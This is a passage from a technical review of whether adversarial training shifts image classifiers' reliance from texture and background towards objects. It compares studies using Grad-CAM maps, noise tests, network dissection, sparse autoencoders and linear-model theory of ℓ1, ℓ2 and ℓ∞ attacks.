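People score 77.6%, so the robust networks are still far from human, but the gain is large and almost the same for both norms. The two robust ResNet-50s classify 62.8% and 63.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, exactly the figures for two networks in Moayeri and colleagues' larger study of backgrounds, so they are very probably the same networks. In that study, ℓ2 training made networks rely more on the background in nearly every test, while ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect. If the two kinds of training increase the use of shape about equally but affect the use of the background differently, a shift towards shape can't by itself determine which part of an image a network uses. This comparison across two papers is probably the best evidence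 that the kind of feature a network uses can change independently of the feature's place in the image.

### Coarse detail and fine detail

Gavrikov explains the shift by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. The barbs of a feather have a high frequency, while the broad dark patch a bird makes against the sky has a low one. A small attack can easily alter texture, which is mostly local and of middle or high frequency. Adversarial training therefore makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies, so it has to rely on coarser structure, including shape.

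Zhang and Zhu had already found support for this by filtering photographs. When they removed the high frequencies, a robust network recognised 71.1% of the photographs it had classified correctly before filtering, compared with 15.8% for the standard network. When they removed the low frequencies instead, the robust network recognised 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%.

Other results fit less well. In Gavrikov's tests, adversarial training hardly changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on images without high frequencies (39.0% for the standard network, 40.3% and 38.5% for the robust ones). Blurring also removes high frequencies, but Itazuri and colleagues found that it hurt their standard and robust networks about equally. Their robust networks did better than the standard ones only under a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, erasing weak edges and keeping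 strong ones. Differences in the filters and in the strength of the training may explain some of this, since Itazuri and colleagues trained against a much weaker attack than most. Gavrikov also acknowledges that adversarial training raised accuracy on stylised images for convolutional networks but lowered it for the transformer, from 57.8% to 48.8%, which the explanation doesn't cover.

Robust networks may not use outlines as such. On images reduced to thin edge lines, Gavrikov's robust ResNet-50s scored 25.6%, barely above the standard network's 23.8%, while people scored 87.1%. A thin line is a high-frequency pattern, and the robust networks seem to need a strong border between two large areas instead, or perhaps the areas themselves.

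This makes it hard to see why the object would benefit more than the background, since a clear sky has even less fine detail than a bird.

### Fewer units for objects

Chen and colleagues dissected 1,152 units in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50, and the same units in robust versions, and found that the robust networks had fewer units for objects and more for colours and textures. Robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units and 34% more texture units than the standard version, but 20% fewer units for objects and 26% fewer for object parts. Robust AlexNet had 117% more colour units and 28% fewer object units. The changes were often largest in the later layers, where a network's features are most specific to its task.

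If adversarial training simply made units fire on objects, dissection should find more object units, but it found 28% fewer in robust AlexNet. A unit for blue responds to both a kingfisher and the sky behind it, so it does not distinguish the object from its background. Even within the "object" category, robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 12 more for ceilings and extra units for sky. The 28% fall is net of the sky and ceiling gains, so the other object units must have fallen by more than 28% overall.

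The unit labels are questionable, however. Chen and colleagues switched off each unit in turn and counted how many cue-conflict images the network then classified differently. In standard AlexNet, switching off a "texture" unit affected almost twice as many images that the network had classified by texture as images it had classified by shape. In robust AlexNet, the two numbers were about equal. One robust unit labelled "banded" helped the network recognise knives and bottles both by shape and by texture. Its overlap with banded regions was only 4%, and it may just as well detect long straight sides.

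Network dissection has no label for a single line or a silhouette, so it must put a unit that detects the edge of a bottle in some other category. Chen and colleagues suggest adding such labels. Until someone does, the rise in "texture" units is compatible with a network that has become better at detecting the outlines of objects. The loss of dog and cat units is harder to reconcile with this explanation, but a network could still recognise a dog by combining several simpler units, none of which matches the whole animal.

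The shift in units also occurs without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues dissected a ResNet-50 that was trained only on stylised photographs and labelled 81% of cue-conflict images by shape. It too had more colour and texture units and fewer object units than the standard network. After fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, it had more object units again and labelled about 80% of the images by texture. In these networks, then, more object units went with more use of texture, perhaps because a "dog" unit often responds to fur.

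### A coloured border

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) reports an experiment that replaced each test image with a flat square of its average colour. A standard ResNet-18 then classified 8.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing gives 10%, while robust ones reached 15.6% to 17.6%. Robust networks also did better on ImageNet, but no network reached even 0.5%, so average colour alone is little help in telling 1,000 classes apart. Itazuri and colleagues' results also suggest that robust networks use colour more. When they reversed the colours of ImageNet photographs, their standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 32.4%, and the robust one's from 71.5% to 23.3%.

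In the second experiment, Carletti and colleagues drew a red, green, blue or white border around each photograph. A border 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet photograph and seldom hides much of the object. Yet it reduced the accuracy of robust networks by more than twice as much as that of standard networks.

This result complicates the claim that the kind of feature has nothing to do with its place. Most ImageNet objects are near the centre, far from the border, so the border should hardly affect a network that relies only on the object, but it will affect one that uses overall colour, wherever the colour appears. Colour and coarse structure extend over large areas, and when the object is small, most of that area is background. A change in the kind of feature could therefore somewhat increase reliance on the background. The border is very artificial, though, and strong colours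 at the edge may disturb a robust network in ways that an ordinary background doesn't.

### Fuller maps and near-duplicates

Carletti and colleagues also examined how much of each feature map is active. They call a map densely active if at least 95% of its activations are above a chosen threshold, and they counted the maps that met this condition for every image in the dataset. Robust networks had more of them than standard networks in every architecture and dataset tested, and the number usually grew with the training budget.

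In a feature map of 7 by 7 positions, 47 of the 49 must be active to reach 95%. If the bird covers 20% of the photograph, it takes up about 10 positions, so at least 37 of the active ones lie elsewhere. A densely active map can't be confined to an object of that size, which rules out the strictest version of object-centric activation for these maps. But a densely active map can still show clearly where the bird is, for example if its value is 5 on the bird and 1 on the background. The count also doesn't measure how much the output depends on these maps. Carletti and colleagues suggest that the densely active maps regulate the others, somewhat like attention, but don't test this.

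To measure redundancy, they computed the cosine similarity of each pair of active maps in a layer, treating each map as a list of numbers:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

A similarity of 1 means that one map is a scaled copy of the other. Carletti and colleagues grouped maps with a similarity above 0.95 and counted a map as redundant if its group contained at least one other map. More robust networks had more redundant maps. They conclude that such a network has fewer distinct channels and so must rely on simple features such as colour. A network with few distinct maps also has less room for separate dog, cat and bird detectors, which is consistent with the dissection results.

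Density and redundancy aren't fully independent findings, because dense maps tend to be similar whatever they detect. Suppose two 7 by 7 maps are 4 everywhere, except that one is 5 at ten positions on the bird and the other is 5 at ten positions on the branch. Their similarity is 0.99, so they count as redundant even though they mark different places. If the value outside the marked positions were 0 instead of 4, their similarity would be 0. Subtracting each map's mean before comparing them would show how much of the redundancy comes from this shared base level.

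The last feature maps of a robust network also contain information that its final layer does not use. Carletti and colleagues kept the body of a robust ResNet-50 fixed and trained a new final layer on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy without an attack rose from 62.8% to 64.1%, while accuracy under attack fell from 38.9% to 34.5%. The scores on RIVAL10 and Waterbirds also depend on a new final layer, so they could reflect features that the original layer ignored.

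### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, examined robust networks with a newer tool. They start from the common assumption that the activations h at one position in a layer are a sum of features:

$$h = \sum_i a_i\,\vec f_i + \vec b$$

Each feature has a direction f_i, and a_i is how strongly it is present. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if few of them are present at once and their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Suppose the "bird" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 other features. An attacker who raises each of those by 0.1 makes "bird" appear to rise by 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2, without adding anything that looks like a bird.

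In a small artificial network that had to store 100 features in 20 units, adversarial training reduced superposition, and interference was about twice as high in the standard version as in the robust one. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations at one position into a list that is, in this case, eight times as long. The version in their main comparison keeps only the k largest entries and reconstructs the original activations from them. If more features overlap, the k entries should leave more out, and the reconstruction error should be larger.

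They tried k = 8, 16 and 32 on ResNet-18s trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. At a given k, the autoencoders consistently rebuilt the activations of more robust networks with less error. (The paper gives layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which belong to a ResNet-50 and not a ResNet-18, so the description probably contains a slip.)

This is compatible with the denser maps that Carletti and colleagues found, because density is the number of positions at which one unit is active, while the autoencoder limits the number of features active at one position. A "smooth blue" feature could be active at 45 of 49 positions and still be one of only eight features active at each.

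Redundancy may even explain the lower error, for which Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis other than reduced superposition. If many units nearly duplicate one another, the activations vary in far fewer directions than there are units, so a short list can describe them more easily, whether or not the features overlap less within those directions. Compressing the same activations with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation, would help test this. If its error falls just as much in robust networks, redundancy is probably the main cause.

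Under either explanation, a feature that is easier to isolate could still represent the sky rather than an object. To test whether the features are active on objects, someone would have to record where each autoencoder feature is active and compare those positions with object masks.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 photographs with Gaussian blur or random noise applied at three fixed strengths. They call this adversarial training, but it involved no attacker, so their finding that it hardly changed the model's autoencoder features contradicts Gorton and Lewis less than it seems to. (The abstract also gives sharpening as an example of a disturbance, but the experiments didn't include it.) Training on blur improved accuracy on blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones, while training on noise improved accuracy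 on noisy photographs but made almost no difference on blurred ones.

They also used a different measure, comparing the autoencoder features of a photograph with those of its blurred copy. The range of similarities was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. But two networks could be equally stable under blur while using quite different features, so the result doesn't establish that the features stayed the same, even for this milder training.

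## Whether a map that highlights the object shows what the network relies on

Moayeri and colleagues, whose noise tests on RIVAL10 counted against adversarial training, also computed Grad-CAM maps for the same networks and photographs. On average, the maps overlapped with the object masks about equally for all types of model, even though relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely. Four other map scores didn't separate the models consistently either, and some of the differences they showed contradicted the noise tests. The maps of robust ResNets matched the object well, yet these networks had the lowest RFS. Among the transformers, DeiTs had better maps than ViTs but a much lower RFS.

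The two methods agreed more when comparing classes than when comparing kinds of training. For photographs of ships and birds, the maps matched the object less well by most scores, and the networks were unusually sensitive to background noise. So Grad-CAM can help find classes where the background matters, even if it is a poor way to compare two kinds of training.

Using several methods, including Grad-CAM, Santos and colleagues found higher attribution on the object in robust networks, so their study roughly agrees with the RIVAL10 study on Grad-CAM. The two studies conflict when results from maps are compared with results from noise, and that conflict already exists within the RIVAL10 study, where the photographs, networks and training were the same.

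### How two networks can share a map

The activation in a Grad-CAM cell depends on much more of the photograph than the square the cell covers. Suppose b measures how bird-like the bird's square is, s measures how sky-like its surroundings are, and both equal 4. In one network, a unit's activation in the bird's cell is b. In another, it is the average of b and s. Both activations are 4, and if the unit is zero in all other cells, the two networks have identical Grad-CAM maps. If we replace the sky so that s falls to 0, the activation stays at 4 in the first network but drops to 2 in the second.

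The plain gradient would show this difference, because it goes back to the pixels, and part of the second network's gradient would lie on the sky. This makes it more informative than Grad-CAM here. But adversarial training acts on the gradient directly, so it may make the gradient tidier without making the network rely more on the object.

### A penalty on the gradient

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a reason for the tidy maps that doesn't involve objects. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

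1. Close to a given photograph, a network's score changes almost in a straight line. A small change to the pixels therefore changes the score by about the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change.
2. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every pixel value by ε. To lower the correct score as much as possible, the attacker moves each value against the sign of its gradient, so the score falls by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This sum is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.
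3. Adversarial training tries to keep the score high after this fall. It therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.
4. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving directly against the gradient, and the fall is then ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. The penalty is on that norm instead.

With a gradient of (3, −4, 0) and a budget of 0.01, the ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score by 0.07 and the ℓ2 attacker by 0.05.

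An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse gradients, in which a few values are large and the rest are close to zero. Suppose a linear classifier has to tell birds from trucks using one pixel in the sky and one on the object. The sky pixel is 0.4 brighter in bird photographs and the object pixel is 0.2 brighter. All three of these classifiers separate the classes by a score of 0.4:

| Weight on the sky pixel | Weight on the object pixel | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
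|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ℓ1 penalty is lowest for the classifier in the top row, whose sparse gradient lies entirely on the sky pixel. The ℓ2 penalty is lowest when the weight is spread over both pixels. Neither penalty depends on which pixel belongs to the object. If the object pixel had the larger difference in brightness, the sparse gradient would lie on the object instead.

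### What the theorem covers

Lunk and colleagues prove a more exact result for networks with two layers and two labels. They let the number of training images and neurons grow, while the perturbation budget and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink to zero at matched rates. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then approach a classifier with the lowest average loss that such networks can reach. Among all classifiers with that loss, it is one that minimises

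$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here f is the classifier, μ is the distribution of images, and the integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The second term measures the classifier's complexity by the total weight a very wide network needs to produce it, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

In this limit the penalty only breaks ties between classifiers with the lowest loss. If the sky adds information about the label, all of these classifiers use it, and the penalty can't change that. Lunk and colleagues illustrate a tie with points in a square, where both labels are equally likely in the central region. In that region, ℓ∞ training produced boundaries parallel to the axes, so the gradient mostly depended on one coordinate at a time, while ℓ2 training produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

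Only one classifier minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so the penalty doesn't affect which classifier is selected as the budget goes to zero. The four steps above therefore probably explain sparse maps in practice better than the theorem does, because they apply when the budget is small but not zero. The theorem's objective also matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions. Lunk and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to more labels and to some deep ResNets, but they haven't proved this.

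### How sparse the gradients are

To measure sparsity, they used Hoyer's score, where g is the gradient and d is the number of values in it:

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

The score is 1 if only one value differs from zero and 0 if all the values are equally large. The networks had two layers, with 4,096 hidden neurons, and were trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Their score was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. Training with the penalty from the paper's theory gave 0.22.

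These are small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A gradient that was equally large on 78% of them and zero on the rest would score 0.12, and one that covered 65% would score 0.20. Gaussian static would score about 0.21, so the robust network's gradient in this experiment was no sparser than static, although it may have looked quite different. The score doesn't capture such a difference because it doesn't depend on position. Shuffling all the pixels of a map, so that the bright ones moved from the bird to the sky, would leave the score unchanged.

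Lunk and colleagues also tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each setting, and ready-made ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both datasets, though they give these values only in charts. Training the ResNet-18s against ℓ2 attacks didn't raise it, and larger ℓ2 budgets even lowered it slightly. This supports the explanation, since only the ℓ∞ attack leads to an ℓ1 penalty. (They also counted values below a fixed threshold, but that count rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks, even if the map keeps its shape.)

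Two results suggest that sparsity and focus on the object are separate. In the two-block experiment described earlier, the ℓ2-trained networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the useless square, although ℓ2 training doesn't seem to make gradients sparser. And when Lunk and colleagues mapped the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores for a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's. A clean map can therefore appear even for a label unrelated to the picture, although this was a single photograph.

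### What a patch's features describe

Attention maps have a similar weakness, because a token may carry information from elsewhere in the photograph. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested whether the features of one part of an object describe only that part. (Metonymy is a figure of speech in which something stands for a thing connected with it, as "the crown" does for a monarch.)

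Researchers passed photographs through a pretrained transformer and averaged the features of the patches on one part, such as a bird's wing. Then they trained a linear layer to predict attributes of all the parts from this average. If the features were local, those from the wing should predict the beak's colour poorly. But with DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, features from a different part predicted an attribute almost as well as features from the part it described.

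Some of this could be real correlation, because birds with yellow beaks may tend to have yellow wings. To measure the rest, Aniraj and colleagues compared two ways of selecting a part. "Late masking" selects the wing's patches after the network has processed the whole photograph. "Early masking" blocks attention between the wing and everything else, so the wing's features depend only on its own pixels. Suppose the wing predicts beak colour with an average precision of 0.65 under late masking and 0.40 under early masking. The 0.40 would come from real correlation, and the extra 0.25 would be leakage from other parts of the photograph. They found such leakage in several pretrained transformers and on three datasets, and early masking greatly reduced it.

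They tested for leakage within the object, and none of the models they describe was adversarially trained. But the same attention layers could also leak information from the sky, so a network could produce Croce and Hein's attention maps and still rely on the background.

The same method could measure this. Researchers could paste birds onto random scenes, so that the bird gives no clue to the scene, and then try to predict the scene from the bird's patches alone. Accuracy above chance would show that information about the scene had leaked into those patches. Comparing standard and robust transformers would then show whether adversarial training reduces this leakage, although the predicted label might not depend on all the leaked information.

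### Where a successful attack changes the image

Attacks are more direct evidence than maps because they change the network's answer. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks on 283 networks with ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the parts of an image that matter for recognising the object. People tended to mark the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars.

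For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 attack that changed the network's answer, then measured its size and the rank correlation between its pattern and the human map. A high correlation means that the attack mostly changed pixels that people find diagnostic. It took larger attacks to change the answers of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, but those attacks matched the human maps less well. The correlation was 0.38 for MixNet-L, which is 79.0% accurate, and −0.15 for a very large transformer that is 89.6% accurate, so attacks on the transformer tended to fall on pixels that people consider unimportant.

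*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) found a similar trend with a passive test, which compared networks' own importance maps with ClickMe. Alignment with people was 38% for the best-aligned network and only 22% for a more accurate one, which scored 85.8% on ImageNet. So maps and attacks can give similar results, at least for a broad trend across networks.

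Linsley and colleagues also trained four ResNet-50s against ℓ∞ attacks of different strengths. Only large attacks changed these robust networks' predictions, and those attacks correlated moderately with the human maps, which made the networks partial exceptions to the trade-off among standard networks. The direction of the effect is clearer in a later version of the study, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, which Feng, Linsley and colleagues presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025. It reports that adversarial training significantly increased both the size of the attack needed and the attack's alignment with the human maps, but lowered accuracy. The abstract gives no figures for the increase.

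This is probably the best evidence from attacks that adversarial training moves a network's sensitivity towards the object. But despite the better alignment, Linsley and colleagues say in the 2023 version that attacks on the robust networks still changed the surroundings at least as much as the object.

Even the increase calls for caution. For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ2 attack points exactly along the gradient, as in the derivation by Etmann and colleagues. Linsley and colleagues used only three attack steps, so their patterns may closely resemble gradient maps. The attack does add a check that a change of this size alters the answer, whereas the gradient only predicts the effect of a tiny change.

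Static could also lower the correlation. Static as strong as the pattern would cut a correlation of 0.30 to roughly 0.21, even if the underlying pattern did not change. If adversarial training mainly removes static, alignment would rise without any shift towards the object. Smoothing every attack pattern before comparing it with the human map would help test this.

An adversarial attack shows where altering the image most easily changes the network's answer, but the network may have relied on other parts of the image for its original answer. For example, an attacker might make the network classify a bird as a kite by drawing faint strings in the sky. This would show that the network is sensitive to changes in the sky, but it may not have used the original sky to recognise the bird.

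*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak overall correlation between models' robustness and their average similarity to human vision, but tests of selectivity for texture or shape strongly predicted robustness. This suggests that robustness is related more to the kind of features a model uses than to how human-like it is in general.

### Two studies, side by side

Santos and colleagues and Moayeri and colleagues differ in almost every part of their design:

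| | Map study | Noise study |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs scored | 1,200 from STL-10 | About 5,300 from RIVAL10 |
| Resolution | 96 × 96 | 224 × 224 |
| Training images | 5,000 in ten classes | About 1.3 million in 1,000 classes |
| Fitted to the ten classes | Whole network, apparently from scratch | New final layer on frozen features |
| Adversarial training | Apparently ℓ∞, about 8/255 | ℓ2, budget of 3 |
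| Score | Mean attribution on the object divided by mean attribution off it | Loss of accuracy from noise on each region |

The attacks in the map study were probably stronger. They could change every pixel value by about 0.031, roughly four times the change that an ℓ2 attack of size 3 can make when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The norm may affect what the network relies on as well as sparsity.

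The narrower training data in the map study may also have made its networks rely more on backgrounds, as in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. But this would affect both the standard and robust networks, so it doesn't explain why the comparison between them came out differently.

Santos and colleagues trained and scored each network on the same task, so their results don't have the uncertainty that a new final layer adds to the noise study.

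The conflict most likely comes from the scores, and the way they treat attribution along the object's outline may explain it. For example, a map of an STL-10 photograph might highlight only a band extending two pixels on either side of the outline of a 40 by 40 pixel object. Slightly more than half of the attribution would then be outside the object. But because the object is much smaller than the background, its mean attribution would be 4.3 times as high as the background's. Under the score used by Santos and colleagues, this would qualify as strong focus on the object.

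In the noise test, noise on either the object or the background disrupts the object's outline, so a network that relies on outlines loses accuracy in both cases. A network that relies on feather texture loses accuracy mostly when the noise is on the bird. If adversarial training shifts a network from texture to outlines, its map score could rise and its RFS could fall, even if its use of the background stayed the same.

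### Whether the noise test is fair to robust networks

Noise can also mislead by changing colour, because clipping the noisy pixel values pulls bright and dark areas towards grey. At the middle noise strength, the average brightness of a patch of sky falls from 0.9 to about 0.76. This shift of about 35 levels out of 255 is far larger than the changes made in adversarial training. Robust networks seem to depend more on overall colour, so the shift may cause part of their drop in accuracy. That part would still be a response to the background, but it wouldn't show that the network uses branches or water as clues. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal ℓ2 noise in both regions, but this doesn't address the colour shift or the problem with outlines.

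The larger comparison by Moayeri's group gives some support to the explanation based on outlines. For ℓ∞ networks, RFS fell as the training budget increased on RIVAL10, where the background noise begins at the edge of the object, but the corresponding score didn't fall on Salient ImageNet-1M, where the expanded masks usually keep the noise some distance from the masked feature. This is weak evidence because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

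The robust ResNets lost more accuracy than the standard ones even on a grey background, which leaves most of an object's outline visible. ℓ2 networks also did worse when researchers swapped one natural background for another. The noise test may exaggerate how much robust networks rely on the background, but it probably didn't create the whole effect for ℓ2 training.

### An experiment that would decide

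The easiest step would be to compute both scores for the same networks. Santos and colleagues already trained standard and robust networks on RIVAL10, which has an object mask for every photograph, but they compared object and background only on STL-10. If the robust networks had better maps and a lower RFS on the same photographs, the conflict would come from the scores rather than from the data or the norm.

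This wouldn't show which score is right. For that, researchers need networks whose reliance they already know. They could paste objects onto backgrounds in two ways, so that either the object or the background determines the label and the other is random. Training one standard and one robust network on each set would give four networks:

| What determines the label | Training | Where a valid map should lie |
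|---|---|---|
| Object | Standard | On the object |
| Object | Adversarial | On the object |
| Background | Standard | On the background |
| Background | Adversarial | On the background |

The last network matters most, because if its map still mainly highlights the object, adversarial training can produce such maps in a network that doesn't rely on the object, and the same could have happened in the map study. The noise test should give a low RFS to both networks that use the background and a high RFS to both that use the object. If the robust network that uses the object gets a much lower RFS than the standard one, the noise test is biased against robust networks.

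The researchers could then apply whichever scores pass to ImageNet networks with the same architecture, using several training runs for each method and norm. They should include a standard network stopped early, so that low accuracy alone can't explain the result. To measure reliance on the background separately, they could swap the background but leave a margin of the original around the object to keep its outline intact. If robust networks have better maps and also lose less accuracy from the swap, Santos and colleagues are right about what the maps mean. If robust networks have better maps but lose as much accuracy as standard networks, or more, adversarial training has improved the maps without making the networks rely less on the background.

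## Whether the type of perturbation decides the outcome

The robust networks in the RIVAL10 study, which seemed to rely on the background, were trained against ℓ2 attacks. Santos and colleagues' robust networks, which had more attribution on the object, were probably trained against ℓ∞ attacks. In their larger comparison of robust networks, Moayeri and colleagues use a model far simpler than a vision network to give a theoretical reason why this difference might matter.

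### What an attack costs a linear model

The model predicts a number Y from a list of features X. Its prediction is the weighted sum ⟨X, θ⟩, where θ is the list of weights. Y depends only on the core features and random noise, but the spurious features correlate with the core ones. An attacker adds a change δ, of size at most ε, to the features.

1. Without an attack, the error is Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. The attack moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩.
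2. By Hölder's inequality, |⟨δ, θ⟩| is at most ε‖θ‖_q, where q is the dual of the attack's norm p, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. For an ℓ∞ attack it is their ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, and for an ℓ1 attack it is the largest absolute weight.
3. Some change within the budget reaches this limit, and the attacker can choose its sign so that it adds to the existing error. The worst-case squared error is therefore (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
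4. The features and the noise follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, so the error without an attack does too. If its standard deviation is σ_θ, its average absolute value is √(2/π) σ_θ, or about 0.80 σ_θ.

Multiplying out the square and averaging gives the loss under attack:

$$L(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

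Ordinary training minimises only the first term, so it finds the true weights, which are zero on every spurious feature. Adversarial training also penalises ‖θ‖_q. Because σ_θ² is at its minimum at the true weights, a small step of size t away from them raises σ_θ² only in proportion to t², but can lower the norm in proportion to t. The best weights under attack therefore differ from the true ones. Whether some of the weight moves to spurious features depends on the choice of norm.

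### Four features with the same information

Suppose a core feature (the bird's shape) and three spurious ones (the branch, the leaves and the sky) always have equal values in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.25 on each of the four, and it will make the same predictions. Spreading the weight cuts its ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.5 but leaves its ℓ1 norm at 1. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move the prediction:

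| Attack | All the weight on the core feature | Weight spread over four features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

An ℓ2 attacker has one budget to share among all the features. If the model uses only the core feature, the attacker can change that feature by the full 0.2, which moves the prediction by 0.2. If the model uses all four features equally, the attacker does best by changing each by 0.1, which moves the prediction by only 4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full 0.2, so the prediction moves by 0.2 in both cases. If the error without an attack is 0.1, spreading the weight lowers the worst-case squared error from 0.09 to 0.04 under an ℓ2 attack but leaves it at 0.09 under an ℓ∞ attack.

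Spreading its weight across features protects the model, but if a bird appears somewhere unusual and the three spurious features drop to zero, the model predicts only a quarter of the right value.

Spurious features normally predict the label less well than core ones, but the contrast between the norms remains. Suppose training against attacks has already pushed the core weight down from 1 to 0.6. Putting a weight of 0.1 on a correlated spurious feature would recover some of the lost accuracy. This raises the ℓ2 norm only from 0.6 to 0.608, so under ℓ2 attacks the first bit of weight on a spurious feature is nearly free. It raises the ℓ1 norm from 0.6 to 0.7, and for the same cost the model could have put the 0.1 back on the core feature, which is the better predictor. (Statisticians know this as the difference between ridge regression, which spreads weight over correlated features, and the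 lasso, which keeps only a few. The ℓ1 norm is also the penalty that Lunk and colleagues used to explain sparse gradients, and Gong (2024), in *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training*, used adversarial training to make gradient maps sparser.)

Moayeri and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the loss and shows that it is convex, so a computer can reliably find its minimum. Their claims about each norm come from minimizing this loss numerically for a model with two core features and three spurious ones. The share of squared weight on the spurious features grew with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but the model ignored those features under ℓ∞ attacks.

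### A feature with a larger scale

The ℓ∞ result changes if a spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature. Suppose the sky feature is always three times the bird feature. A weight of 1/3 on the sky then gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the bird, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move the prediction by only 0.067 instead of 0.2. The best defence is therefore to put all the weight on the sky.

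With one core feature and one imperfectly correlated spurious feature, ℓ∞ training uses the spurious feature only if its scale relative to the core feature, times the correlation, is more than 1. This is because adding a small weight to either feature increases the ℓ1 norm by the same amount, but the error reduction from the spurious feature equals that from the core feature multiplied by the relative scale and the correlation. For a correlation of 0.8, the spurious feature's scale must be more than 1.25 times the core feature's.

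Under ℓ2 attacks, scale affects only how much the model uses a spurious feature. If the core feature in the four-feature example had three times the scale of each of the others, the best weights against an ℓ2 attacker would still put 25% of the squared weight on the spurious features, whereas the best weights against an ℓ∞ attacker would put none there.

Moayeri and colleagues also randomly disturbed the correlation between core and spurious features, and compared models that could use every feature with models restricted to the core ones. The models that used every feature were consistently more vulnerable to this change. For ℓ∞ attacks, they had set the scale of the spurious features to 3, because the ℓ∞ model had not used them at equal scale.

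In a photograph, scale is roughly how much the pixels must change to make one class's background look like another's. Turning sky into grass takes a large change, while turning one kind of reed bed into another may take a small one.

### How well the theory fits real networks

The theory matches the main pattern in the ImageNet networks, where ℓ2 training increased reliance on the background more consistently than ℓ∞ training. It also fits the earlier two-block experiment, in which ℓ2-trained networks ignored a plain square next to a digit. The square was uncorrelated with the label, so putting weight on it would only have hurt the network's performance.

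A few ℓ∞-trained wide ResNets seemed to rely on the background less than the standard network did. The linear model can't produce this result because ordinary training already ignores spurious features in it, so ℓ∞ training has no reliance on them to reduce. Real standard networks do use backgrounds, and the four-feature example suggests how to change the model to reflect this. When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero spreads the weight over all four features. If the core feature had the largest scale, ℓ∞ training would then move all the weight onto it. This might explain the wide ResNets, but confirming it would require measuring feature scale in those networks.

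The results on Salient ImageNet-1M are harder to explain, because larger ℓ∞ budgets didn't lower the score for sensitivity to core features, although they lowered the corresponding score on RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the spurious features in Salient ImageNet-1M have a smaller scale. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, a small change can make a background fit a different class. RIVAL10 has only ten classes, generally with very different backgrounds, so the change has to be larger.

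The problem with this explanation is that both tests used the same networks. The networks were adversarially trained only once, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the spurious features had the same scale during that training for both tests. For RIVAL10, only a new final layer was fitted, on unaltered photographs. That layer may have picked up broad background features that the original layer ignored, but the theory describes adversarial training, and this layer wasn't trained adversarially. The theory also doesn't explain why those features would become easier to use as the ℓ∞ budget grows. The previous section's explanation, that the noise disrupts the object's outline in one test but mostly not in the other, seems at least as likely.

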